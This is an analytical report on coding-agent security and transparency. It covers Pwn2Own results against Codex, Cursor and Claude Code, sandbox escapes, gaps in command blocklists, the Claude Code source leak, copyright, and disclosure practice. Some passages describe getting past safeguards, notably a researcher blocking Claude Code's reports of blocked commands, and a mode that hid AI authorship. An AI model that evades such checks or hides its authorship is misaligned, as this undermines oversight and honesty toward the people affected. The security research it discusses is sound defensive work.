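OpenAI publishes Codex CLI's harness, so attackers can easily read its permission rules and sandbox code. If publishing a harness were very dangerous, Codex should be much easier to break into than its closed-source competitors.

Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating previously unknown flaws in popular products, offers a rough comparison. Its 2026 event in Berlin had a category for coding agents, with Codex, Claude Code and Cursor as targets. Entrants had to break through a security boundary during ordinary use, for instance by having the agent open a web page or project they controlled. The rules excluded attacks that only tricked the model into saying something forbidden.

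*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports real flaws in all three products. One entrant broke into Codex with a single flaw and won $40,000. Two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendor already knew about.

These results don't show whether Codex is safer than the others, because the numbers are tiny and depend on which products the entrants chose to study. But being closed didn't protect Cursor. The repeated discoveries also show that separate researchers often find the same flaw. When one of them reports it, the vendor can fix something that an attacker might well have found later.

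Making Codex's code public also limits the protections OpenAI can put in the client. If OpenAI added an unannounced check for abuse, anyone could read the check the day it appeared.

### Protections that survive publication

In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Adversa AI applies this principle to agents. Some of an agent's protections meet this standard, but others stop working once people know about them.

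Isolation by the operating system can protect users even when an attacker understands its rules. If a sandbox denies a command access to a folder, the command can't open it. Codex has such a sandbox for each major operating system. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that Claude Code now offers isolation of files and network connections as well. They also point out that the same skill can run in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers but with all of the user's privileges in Claude Code, so users are protected only if isolation is on in their own setup.

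Sandboxes can have flaws. Rashidi gives the example of runc, software that many container systems depend on. A flaw found in it in 2024 let a program escape its container and reach the rest of the computer. Publishing a sandbox's code could help an attacker find such a flaw, but a sound sandbox still works when people can read its code.

Lists of forbidden commands are weaker because there are usually several ways to achieve the same result. Rashidi describes a study, ShellSieve, that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found gaps in 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of gap. Reading a list makes its gaps easier to find, but keeping it secret doesn't remove them, and an attacker with a copy of the client can keep testing its checks in private. Claude Code reported blocked commands to Anthropic, which might have revealed repeated attempts, but Chester noticed the reports in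 captured traffic and stopped them.

Abuse detection often depends on concealment. The marked date line in Claude Code lost most of its value once developers had described it. Anthropic couldn't have fixed this the way it would fix a faulty permission check, because the problem was that people knew about it. The British government has a policy of publishing its code, but *Making source code open and reusable* allows public bodies to keep some code closed for security reasons, and its example is code that protects against fraud.

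Vendors can put this kind of protection on their servers, where users can't read it. For example, a server can check for accounts that send far more requests than one person could, without any hidden code in the client. But it may not have access to settings on the user's own computer. A vendor that relies on hidden client code should expect outsiders to find it, and should plan how to respond.

### Release checks that would have caught the source map

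A vendor that wants to keep its source private can check each package before releasing it. Any one of three simple checks would have had a good chance of catching the Claude Code source map.

The first is a list of permitted files. Unlike the list of exclusions that Claude Code's package reportedly relied on, it keeps out new kinds of file by default. Suppose a toy agent's package file contains this line:

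```
"files": ["cli.js"]
```

npm will then publish `cli.js` and a few standard files, such as the licence and the README. If the build tool starts producing `cli.js.map`, npm will leave it out. The list should name individual files where possible, because permitting a whole folder would also permit a source map inside it.

Developers can also run `npm pack --dry-run`, which lists the files a release would contain, with their sizes, without publishing anything. Before the March release, it would have shown a source map several times the size of the program. This works only if someone reads the list, and people who publish releases several times a week may stop checking it.

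An automated gate is a program that inspects the package and blocks its release if it breaks a rule, without relying on anyone to notice the problem. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) presents one built after the leak. It opens every source map and, under the default rules, blocks the release if the field for the original code is filled.

Xie created eight small projects to test the gate and planted faults in seven of them. The gate blocked all seven and passed the clean one. One of the faulty projects imitated the Claude Code package, and the gate found ten problems in it. Because Xie made the projects and planted the faults, the results don't show how often the gate would miss a problem or raise a false alarm in a real product.

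Xie partly blames the leak on a Bun bug, which Bun's creator ruled out as the cause, but the gate would have detected the source map regardless of what produced it.

The check has to run when the vendor publishes the package. A check on the code saved to the project's history would have missed the map, because the build tool created it later. A script in Claude Code's package blocked unauthorised publishing, but an authorised release can still contain the wrong files. Xie recommends running the check on the company's build servers as well as on the developer's computer, so that one person in a hurry can't skip it.

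The same gate can search for passwords and private keys. Open-source vendors need that check too, because attackers can use a published key to get access without first finding a flaw in the code.

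## Copyright, contracts and the conduct of researchers

People who find an agent's code can download it, analyse it, quote it, redistribute it or rebuild its design. A person can be legally safe doing one of these and clearly in the wrong doing another, but people arguing about the Claude Code leak of March 2026 often didn't distinguish between them. For Claude Code, the legal position also depends on whether the file is the minified program that Anthropic meant to ship or the readable source it released by accident, and on whether it came from Anthropic or from someone else's copy.

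### Downloading a package

Downloading a program makes a copy of it, and in the United States and the European Union the right to make copies belongs to the copyright owner. Downloading the ordinary package is not a problem, because Anthropic publishes it on npm for people to install. Anyone who installed version 2.1.88 before Anthropic withdrew it also received the source map from Anthropic itself.

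A person who took the source from a GitHub mirror got it from someone who had no right to distribute it. In the US, that person would probably have to rely on fair use, a defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. In the EU, the 2009 Software Directive lets people with "a right to use a copy" study a program, but someone with only a mirrored copy may not qualify.

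### Analysing it

Under Article 5(3) of the Software Directive, a person entitled to use a program may "observe, study or test" how it functions while running, displaying or storing it, in order to learn the ideas behind it. Article 8 voids any contract term contrary to this right. Recording the traffic of one's own copy of Claude Code fits Article 5(3) well.

Restoring a minified bundle to readable code is harder to justify. Article 6 allows decompilation only when it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with another program. This might cover someone writing an editor extension that connects to Claude Code, but it would not cover someone surveying its architecture. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Top System* (2021) that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors, subject to any conditions in the contract. It is unsettled whether tidying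 minified JavaScript counts as decompilation, since the code was never compiled.

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible works, including software, unless the owner has reserved that right. A script that extracts every tool definition from a bundle might count as data mining, though this too is untested.

US courts decide similar questions under fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed Accolade to disassemble Sega's game software because it had a legitimate reason to study the parts that copyright doesn't protect and no other way to reach them. A researcher who takes apart an agent to describe how it works has a reasonable argument along the same lines.

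Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act separately prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a work. Minification probably isn't such a measure, since anyone can open the file. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), another appeals court found that an authentication check did not control access to a printer's software, because buyers could read the software directly. Claude Code's check for debuggers, which Zechner removed, is more arguably such a measure, but the program's text was readable even with the check in place.

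If section 1201 does apply, an exemption renewed in October 2024 protects good-faith security research. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device or with the owner's permission, avoid harming the public, and use the results mainly to improve security. The exemption doesn't cover distributing circumvention tools, and it wouldn't cover a study of architecture with no security purpose. It is also no defence under other laws. In the same review, the Library of Congress refused a proposed exemption for research into bias and other faults in AI systems. The Copyright Office had found that the obstacles researchers described were mainly caused by things other than section 1201.

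Contracts can forbid what copyright allows. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms prohibited users from reverse-engineering its services, except where the law makes such a ban invalid. US courts have disagreed about these clauses, enforcing one in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) and refusing to enforce another in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988). Someone who unpacks the npm archive without ever opening an account may not have agreed to the terms. For those who have, the most likely penalty is that the vendor closes their account, which it can do without going to court.

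Trade-secret law is less of an obstacle to reading the minified program. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 permits people to study and disassemble products on public sale. The leaked source is a harder case because the US act also covers people who know, or should know, that they have learned a secret "by accident or mistake", if they find this out before materially changing their position. But the information must still be secret, which is difficult to argue after tens of thousands of people have copied it.

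### Quoting it

A short quotation in a critical article is a typical case of fair use in the US. The legal risk grows with the length of the passage. It is also higher if a court considers the code unpublished, because the Supreme Court gave unpublished work more protection in *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985). It is an open question whether a company "publishes" its source code by leaving it in a package by mistake.

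The quotation exception in EU law covers only works that have lawfully been made available to the public, and the Software Directive has no such exception for code. A system prompt may be easier to quote than a function because it is ordinary prose, which a court might treat as a literary text rather than as part of a program. Very short extracts may contain too little creative work for copyright to protect.

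Ong and Vikati's *Claude Code's Leak* illustrates how much source code researchers can quote. They searched the source for companies that receive special treatment and found, for example, a list of 489 names of tools whose output Claude Code condenses into a summary. They printed short pieces of code and large parts of the lists, stated that the code belongs to Anthropic, and declined to host it. The lists are mostly facts, which copyright protects weakly, and readers needed them to see which companies benefited. Printing whole source files would have been much harder to defend.

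### Redistributing it

Uploading the complete source is the most clearly infringing of the five acts, assuming copyright protects the code. Anthropic responded with a notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The DMCA protects a website from liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material that a copyright owner identifies. No judge reviews the owner's claim before the website removes the material.

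Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, and Herter both report 8,100 notices or requests, but that appears to be the number of repositories affected. Ars Technica describes a single notice, received late on 31 March, which named one repository of leaked code and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original.

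The sweep caught people who had never touched the leaked code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one developer lost a fork of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository that contained only skills, examples and documentation, and that another had only edited a skill. The most likely explanation is that GitHub treated the leaked copy and the forks of the public repository as one network.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that this "was not intentional" and that the company was working with GitHub to fix it. According to Jenkins, Anthropic narrowed the request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, so GitHub could restore the rest.

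Anthropic had reason to expect GitHub to apply the 2026 notice broadly. In March 2025, after the earlier leak of Claude Code, Anthropic sent a notice that GitHub (2025) applied to a network of 438 repositories for the same stated reason, and GitHub applied another notice, dated the same day, to a network of 15. GitHub had promised in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) not to disable forks automatically unless a notice explicitly included them. In 2026, it treated one general allegation as enough to include thousands of forks that the notice didn't name.

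Section 512(f) of the Copyright Act makes the sender of a takedown notice liable for *knowingly* misrepresenting that material infringes, so an honest mistake doesn't create liability. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, overstated the law when he called it illegal to file a notice against something that breaks no copyright. Owners of disabled repositories can send a counter-notice, after which the site normally restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. Anthropic isn't alone in sending notices that affect many repositories. Jenkins cites GitHub figures for 2025 in which 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

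Takedowns couldn't erase the leaked source, but they may still have had a legal purpose. Gregg and Koustenis (2026) note in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* that a trade-secret claim would depend partly on whether Anthropic acted promptly to limit the disclosure.

### Rebuilding it: Claw Code

Copyright protects the way a program is written, not the ideas or functions behind it, under both section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act and Article 1(2) of the EU Software Directive. Developers may therefore build an agent with a loop, a permission check and a way of shortening long conversations, even if they learned of these features from Claude Code. However, proving that they copied only the ideas is difficult.

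A clean-room process can produce that proof. Meeker (2025), in *AI Could Be Your Next Team for Clean Room Development*, describes how one team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does, and a separate team writes new code from that specification. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), an employee had copied a rival's code into Altai's product. Altai then excluded that employee, locked the original away and had other programmers rewrite the product. The court found that the rewrite did not infringe copyright, but sent the trade-secret claims back for further proceedings.

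Claw Code began within hours of the March leak. Its creator, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's Codex to port Claude Code's core features to Python and called the result a clean-room rewrite. Jin's own account, published as instructkr (2026), in *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, doesn't support that description:

| What a clean room requires | What Jin reported |
|---|---|
| The writers of the new code have never seen the original | Jin "originally studied the exposed codebase" |
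| Only a specification passes from readers to writers | A single AI-driven session ran from reading the original's structure to producing the Python version |
| The original stays out of reach | The project included a "parity audit" to compare the port with a local archive, when present |

In a later copy of the same document, instructkr lists "cleanroom passes" that consisted of testing and cleaning up names and branding. "Claude Code" had become "Claw Code" throughout, even inside a quotation from the Wall Street Journal. Renaming doesn't make code independent of the original, though it can hide where the code came from.

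Failing the clean-room test makes copying easier to prove, but Anthropic would still have to show that Claw Code is substantially similar to the protected parts of Claude Code. Mondaq's *AI code leak exposes the fault lines of copyright* points out that translating code into another programming language can create an unauthorised derivative work. EU law likewise reserves translation and adaptation to the owner. Jin wrote that the port "mirrors" the original's top-level files, subsystem names and lists of commands and tools. A court would have to separate creative choices in that structure from names and divisions that any similar program would need.

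The early port was also much smaller than some accounts suggest. Gregg and Koustenis describe 512,000 lines "rewritten" overnight, and O'Reilly's *Who owns the code Claude wrote* says a developer rewrote "the entire thing". But Jin described the port as incomplete, and several of its modules contained only lists of features to be ported or printed summaries of progress. An outline contains less that could infringe copyright, though the later version, written in the programming language Rust, did much more.

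Fair use might excuse some copying. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse parts of Java's programming interface so that programmers could apply their existing skills on a new platform. Jenkins doubts that Claw Code's purpose is different enough, and asks whether Anthropic would lose subscriptions to it. According to UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, the program accepts paid API keys from Anthropic or OpenAI but not a Claude subscription. Some users would still pay Anthropic, while others would pay OpenAI instead.

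Anthropic aimed its takedown at direct copies, so the legality of Claw Code, a rewrite, was never tested. Some commentators still took the fact that it stayed online as a sign that it was lawful. Gregg and Koustenis knew of no lawsuit against it as of 8 April 2026, and no court had by then decided whether an AI system that reads the original can produce an independent work.

A more careful AI rewrite is possible. Willison quotes a developer who used Claude to rewrite chardet, a library that detects how text is encoded. By their account, the developer began with a design document and an empty repository, gave the model no access to the old source, and told it not to draw on code under the old type of licence. Even that may not be enough. In *How to check copyright?*, ballombe (2025), a commenter on the site LWN, argues that a model trained on all of GitHub has already seen the original and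 so can't join the clean team. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* lists this among the unanswered questions. For the Claude Code source leaked in 2026, this would be less of a problem if the model was trained before the leak, although it might still have seen the minified program or the source that leaked in 2025.

### Whether copyright protects code written by AI

All of Anthropic's copyright claims depend on it owning a copyright in Claude Code. Jenkins quotes a report that Claude Code wrote around 90% of its own code. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) states flatly that copyright doesn't protect source code "largely" written by AI.

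The US authorities are less absolute. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an appeals court refused copyright in a picture because the applicant had named a machine as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026. The courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute when working with AI. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to count as the author, but that people can own what they add, select or arrange. The Office had already applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with AI-generated pictures, by protecting the text and the arrangement but not the pictures.

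On that reasoning, Anthropic may own the parts its engineers wrote or substantially changed, and perhaps the creative arrangement of the whole, but not every generated function. A figure of 90% can't establish what Anthropic owns, because it doesn't measure how much of the design and editing people did. In the EU, the Software Directive protects a program that is "the author's own intellectual creation" and doesn't mention AI authorship.

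Anthropic could send a takedown notice without resolving this. To sue over a US work, it would first have to apply for registration, and the Copyright Office expects applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. A lawsuit against Claw Code could therefore force Anthropic to say which parts of its product people had written. That may be one reason for caution, though the company hasn't said so.

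The same doubt applies to Jin's port, but it is a separate issue. Jenkins suggests that Claw Code's probable lack of originality makes it a derivative work. Mondaq argues more convincingly that what matters is whether the port copied protected expression from Claude Code, not whether the port has its own copyright. Trade-secret and contract claims don't depend on human authorship.

### Three ways to treat the exposed source

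Researchers had to make their own decisions while these questions were open. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) began with 22 candidate agents and kept only those with readable source in a public repository, which excluded Claude Code. Rombaut gave a practical reason for this rule, but it also has an ethical advantage, because the study gained nothing from Anthropic's mistake. Anyone can check the study's claims against a named file and line. The drawback is that a vendor can avoid this kind of scrutiny by not publishing its source, however many people depend on its product.

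Liu and colleagues used the exposed source and added a disclaimer saying that the rights in the code belong to Anthropic and that they had used no "private, confidential, or unauthorized materials". The acknowledgement of Anthropic's rights is fair, but the claim about the materials is disputable, since their paper is dated two weeks after Anthropic began having copies removed. A disclaimer can show good faith, but it does not grant permission to use the code.

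The best argument for publishing the paper is public interest, because Anthropic had not given people who let Claude Code run commands a detailed account of its design. The paper mostly describes the code instead of reproducing it, so it is a poor substitute for the source. But it also describes unreleased work such as Kairos, which affected no customer and which Anthropic had a legitimate interest in keeping private. The researchers could have left that out without weakening their account of the product people were using.

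Barbaste and colleagues made a similar choice and were more open about its scientific drawback. They call the Claude Code analysis "the weakest link on reproducibility", because readers can retrieve the source of the other ten systems from public records. They suggest testing their claims against Anthropic's public developer kit and the current program. Including Claude Code makes their comparison more complete than Rombaut's, but readers who want to check the original evidence must still find a copy that Anthropic may have removed. The paper identifies that copy only as a March 2026 snapshot, although a published hash would have identified it exactly without distributing any code.

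As a middle course, researchers can use the exposed source to find something, then confirm it in the program that Anthropic deliberately shipped and cite that program. This works for prompts, tool definitions and most permission checks, but not for code that the public build leaves out, which is also the code the public has the least reason to examine. The objection to reading the exposed source remains, but readers can check the evidence.

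People who might later build a competing agent have more reason to avoid reading leaked code. ballombe recalls that when some Windows code leaked, developers of Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems, were advised not to look at it in case it "tainted" their work.

### When to tell the vendor first

A researcher who finds a security flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, telling the vendor privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Google's Project Zero security team normally allows 90 days. The delay is justified when publication would help attackers before users can protect themselves. Check Point's findings about Claude Code's settings files met this condition, and the company waited for Anthropic's fixes before publishing them.

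The case for waiting is much weaker when the vendor built the behaviour on purpose. Anthropic already knew about the marked date line, and publishing it gave attackers no way into anyone's computer. Immediate publication hurt Anthropic's enforcement, but it served users better because they couldn't decide what to do until someone told them. Immediate publication is also better when a client is uploading private files, as a user reported of Grok Build. Each day of delay could expose more passwords, while a public warning lets people stop using the program and change their passwords.

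Some findings belong to both groups. If an undocumented function also created a security hole, a researcher could publish that the function exists and how to switch it off, but withhold the details needed to exploit the hole. Vendors may also deny that there is a flaw, as Anthropic did with two of Phoenix Security's reports. A researcher then has little reason to wait for a fix, but should still include the vendor's reasons with the finding.

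Researchers acting in good faith have only partial legal protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Someone who examines a client on their own computer runs little risk under the act, but the risk is much larger if they go on to probe the vendor's servers without permission.

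The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires each country to appoint a coordinator who can pass reports between researchers and vendors, and lets researchers report anonymously. It doesn't grant immunity, which depends on national law. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to serve the general public interest, someone who exposes a hidden function in a blog post may have a defence. The corresponding US immunity doesn't cover such a post, because it mainly applies to confidential reports of suspected crimes to officials or lawyers.

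Vendors can reduce the legal risk to researchers by promising in their disclosure policies not to sue those who follow set rules. The promise is most useful if it covers reverse engineering of the client and reports of privacy problems as well as security flaws. Otherwise, a researcher who reports a hidden data field may have less protection than one who reports a security flaw that exposes the field's contents.

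## What developers disclose and what inspection adds

Outsiders would have less reason to inspect agents if developers published more about them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much developers publish. It records the public information about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. One of them is Claude Code, whose source leaked in March 2026, the month after the Index came out, so readers can compare what Anthropic had disclosed with what inspection found.

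### How the Index chose and recorded agents

The researchers used AI research tools to find 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, plan towards broad goals, act through tools and handle vague instructions. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skill, and it needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 web searches, 20,000 GitHub stars or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The researchers excluded GitHub Copilot because it is only for coding, but included Claude Code because it can do other kinds of work by writing code.

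Twelve of the chosen agents are chat products with tools, five operate a web browser and 13 automate business tasks. For each one, the researchers filled in 45 fields on topics such as ownership, memory, user approval and safety testing. They relied on documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded and four made substantive comments.

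The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus had information in one. A developer with empty fields may still have run tests and kept the results private.

By the paper's main count, four agents (13.3%) had their own system card, a document in which a developer reports its safety tests. These were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The count may vary because the safety fields in the Index's Claude Code entry cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on agentic misuse but describes a model, not the Claude Code product. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes the same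 four agents more loosely, as disclosing "any agentic safety evaluations".

On the stricter count, the share falls to 6.7%. The difference matters because a model's test results may not hold for every harness that uses it. For example, a card for Opus 4.5 can't show whether Claude Code applies its permission rules correctly.

### The Claude Code entry and the code

| Subject | What the Index recorded | What inspection found |
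|---|---|---|
| User approval | Claude Code asks before it runs commands or edits files | The order in which it applies rules, and cases where it applied them wrongly |
| Openness about being an AI | Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to impersonate a person | Undercover mode, which hid AI authorship in public projects |
| Technical identification | The names that Anthropic's web software gives to the sites it visits | The marked date line, which reported some users' settings to Anthropic |
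| Incidents and vulnerabilities | A spying campaign that used AI | Several security flaws in the client |

This comparison is partly unfair to the Index. The marked date line reached users in April 2026, three months after the cut-off. The usage policy governs Anthropic's customers, whereas undercover mode was for its employees. Still, the researchers had inferred from the policy that people who deploy Claude must not hide that it is an AI, and Anthropic didn't follow that rule in its own use of the product.

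The researchers could have listed one of the missing security flaws without inspecting any code, because it already had a public record in 2025. It was one of the settings-file flaws that Check Point found.

The Index also has no field for the system prompt or for the data that a client sends to its developer. If the next edition added these fields, readers could at least see which developers publish nothing on these subjects. Inspection can't replace the Index on some other subjects, because a client's code doesn't show which security certificates a company holds or whether an outside laboratory has tested its models.

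Public registers don't always describe discoveries accurately. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users*, an AI-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, summarises the allegation about the marked date line. But the reason it gives for listing the case is about a boss whose use of AI projections distressed an employee, which evidently belongs to another incident.

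### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

Anthropic publishes an archive of the system prompts for its Claude chat products, going back to July 2024. In April 2026, Willison had Claude Code split the archive into dated files, which he used to compare the prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 line by line. He called Anthropic the only major lab to publish such prompts, although xAI had put prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub in 2025. The archive doesn't cover Claude Code, so when Willison wanted to read that product's prompt in October 2025, he had to intercept a request.

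xAI's experience shows how a published prompt can mislead. In July 2025, Grok began to produce antisemitic posts. Willison looked through the published prompt and guessed that the cause was a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI later blamed other instructions, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". That text had never appeared in the public files. xAI updated the files by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each prompt automatically when it went into use.

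OpenAI publishes much more of its agent. The command-line program, the developer kit and the server component that connects Codex to other applications are open source, according to *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026). Model access and OpenAI's hosted services remain separate. OpenAI's *Open source* page lists the editor extension and Codex web as not open source. In July 2026, OpenAI made a similar division with its security product, releasing the client but restricting access to the scanner (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*).

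Bolin points out that Codex's public issues and pull requests record many of the reasons for its design, which readers of a minified bundle would have to guess. OpenAI was still adding explanations in November 2026, when *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described how the program limits commands on each operating system. An open repository also lets readers learn about new features quickly. When Codex gained a command in April 2026 that keeps it working towards a goal, Willison found two prompt files that seemed to implement most of the feature.

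Codex is open source, but users can no longer read some of the text that passes through it. When the main agent delegates a task, it writes instructions for a subagent, and these used to be readable in the session history. ignatremizov reported in *Regression*, on GitHub, that a change merged on 5 June 2026 had encrypted them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* found that the encryption was compulsory with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not with Luna, the smallest version. Some subagents also failed because the software couldn't decrypt their instructions.

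OpenAI hadn't given a reason. Users suspected that it wanted to stop rivals from training models on the instructions. The Decoder wrote that privacy was an equally plausible reason, because OpenAI already encrypts some intermediate data to avoid storing readable copies on its servers. Either way, a developer whose subagent deletes the wrong file can no longer read what the main agent told it to do. Because the repository is public, users could trace the problem to a single change and its date.

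Google has moved its consumer product in the other direction. Gemini CLI was open source and had more than 100,000 GitHub stars. In May 2026, Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) told individual users to switch to Antigravity CLI. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that Gemini CLI stopped serving free users and AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June. Companies with the right licences and anyone with a paid API key can still use it.

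Google said it made the move to concentrate on one product for teams of agents. The announcement doesn't mention the new program's licence, but Google ships it without source, and FOSS Force (2026) calls it proprietary. The announcement does mention "a powerful server-side harness". If Google runs more of the harness on its servers, even decompiling Antigravity CLI will reveal less about the agent than Gemini CLI's source did.

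In October 2026 Google released another open-source program, with the confusingly similar name Gemini API CLI. VibeTested's *Gemini API CLI* (2026) explains that it is a tool agents can use to generate images or research a subject, not a coding agent. It doesn't replace the source that consumers lost.

### What law and voluntary commitments require

Neither EU law nor US federal law requires a developer to publish an agent's client code or system prompt. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose prompts, but mostly to officials.

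The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. These powers concern the model, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

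Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should include the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office. One model can run under many system prompts, so it is unclear whether a developer must supply the prompt for each product, such as Claude Code. The report is not automatically public.

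Since August 2026, the Act has also required systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious, as it is to someone typing a request into Codex. The rule might matter more to a volunteer who receives a pull request from an agent, but it is debatable whether that counts as direct interaction.

The Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, include limited access to source code for officials. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of these rules until at least December 2027. The rules wouldn't normally cover an agent used for ordinary programming.

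Older privacy law is more relevant to telemetry. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies must tell people why they collect personal data, who receives it and how long they keep it. The ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a company reads information stored on someone's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. A European company that routed Claude Code through its own gateway could argue that the check behind the marked date line broke this rule. Anthropic could reply that preventing abuse is part of the service, though the exception is narrow.

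The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates client code directly, but only for security. Since September 2026, makers of software sold in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also keep a list of their software's components, which regulators can request but the public can't.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. Neither document has to describe what data an agent's client software sends back to the developer.

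Under a White House accord of September 2026, AI companies made a voluntary commitment to bring in outside auditors. How much this helps users depends on what the auditors examine. An audit of a company's internal controls might cover how it checks a package before release, which would be relevant to the March leak, but it wouldn't necessarily cover prompts, telemetry or the code that users run.

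### How much developers should disclose

The strongest argument for wider disclosure is that users give coding agents access to their own files, and they can't sensibly decide which files to expose if they don't know what the agent reports to its maker. Browser agents carry similar risks. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Staufer as saying that these agents can make purchases and use people's accounts, so a security flaw can cause immediate harm.

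Inspection is a poor substitute for telling users what client code does. The marked date line went unnoticed for about three months, and most users couldn't have found it themselves. Silence also tends to hide the code from the wrong people, because a determined reseller can pay someone to read the program, while an ordinary customer relies on a volunteer to read it and write a blog post.

Developers can legitimately withhold some details to prevent abuse, such as the list of suspicious domains. They can also reasonably withhold unreleased features and text that stays on a server for competitive reasons, but competition is a weak reason to withhold a prompt that any competitor can extract from the client in an afternoon.

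More detail can also leave people worse informed. If Anthropic had voluntarily published all its source code, some readers would still have reported Kairos as a working feature. A list of hundreds of internal switches would be accurate but useless to most customers. Developers can reduce this problem by stating which version and which users each disclosure covers, but some people will still quote disclosures without that information.

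### Published prompts with change histories

Some measures would let outsiders check a developer's claims, others would only give them more claims to trust, and publishing prompts does some of both.

When an agent's client supplies the prompt, a researcher can record a request and compare it with the published text, which would immediately reveal any sentence missing from the published version. Nobody outside the developer can make that comparison for text added on a server. The developer could publish a hash of the server's prompt, but users would still have to trust that the model received the text that was hashed.

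A useful archive would include the main prompt, tool definitions and any variants the developer is testing, with the dates, models and product versions for each text. Automatic publication would prevent honest lapses like xAI's. It wouldn't stop a developer from deliberately leaving out a second prompt, though someone might discover the omission if that prompt passed through the client.

Developers would lose little by disclosing client prompts, since readers can already extract them. Adding a short reason beside each change would give readers information they can't get by extraction. A note such as "temporary fix for a habit in GPT-5.5" would have spared readers of Codex's goblin rule much speculation, though they would have had to take OpenAI's word for the reason.

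### A list of the data that a client sends

Codex CLI sends usage data to OpenAI unless the user changes a setting, according to Brethof AI's *Codex CLI review*. Users can check the public code to see what the data includes, but few will. They would be better served by a plain list that states, for each item, when the client sends it, what the developer uses it for, how long the developer keeps it and how to stop it being sent.

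The list would have to cover information hidden in prompts as well as ordinary telemetry. An entry for the marked date line could have read: "If you use a custom server, we check its address and your time zone for signs of unauthorised resale."

Researchers could test such a list by capturing traffic and looking for data the list omits. Finding an unlisted field would prove the list incomplete, but finding none would not prove it complete, because the software sends some data only under unusual settings. Reading the code would help find those cases. Outsiders could not verify how long the developer keeps the data, but a company that published a false list would still risk action by the Federal Trade Commission, because US law prohibits deceptive business practices.

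### Notice of experiments

Developers could announce that they are running a test on users and publish the details when it ends. Withholding the details until then would keep most tests valid, since users who know exactly what is being measured may change their behaviour.

If disclosure is delayed, outsiders may also reveal a test first. Anthropic's engineer described the marked date line, released on 2 April, as an experiment. If the company had been required to disclose every experiment within 90 days of release, it would have had until 1 July. Thereallo published a full analysis a day earlier, on 30 June. Users therefore need at least a general notice when a test that affects privacy begins.

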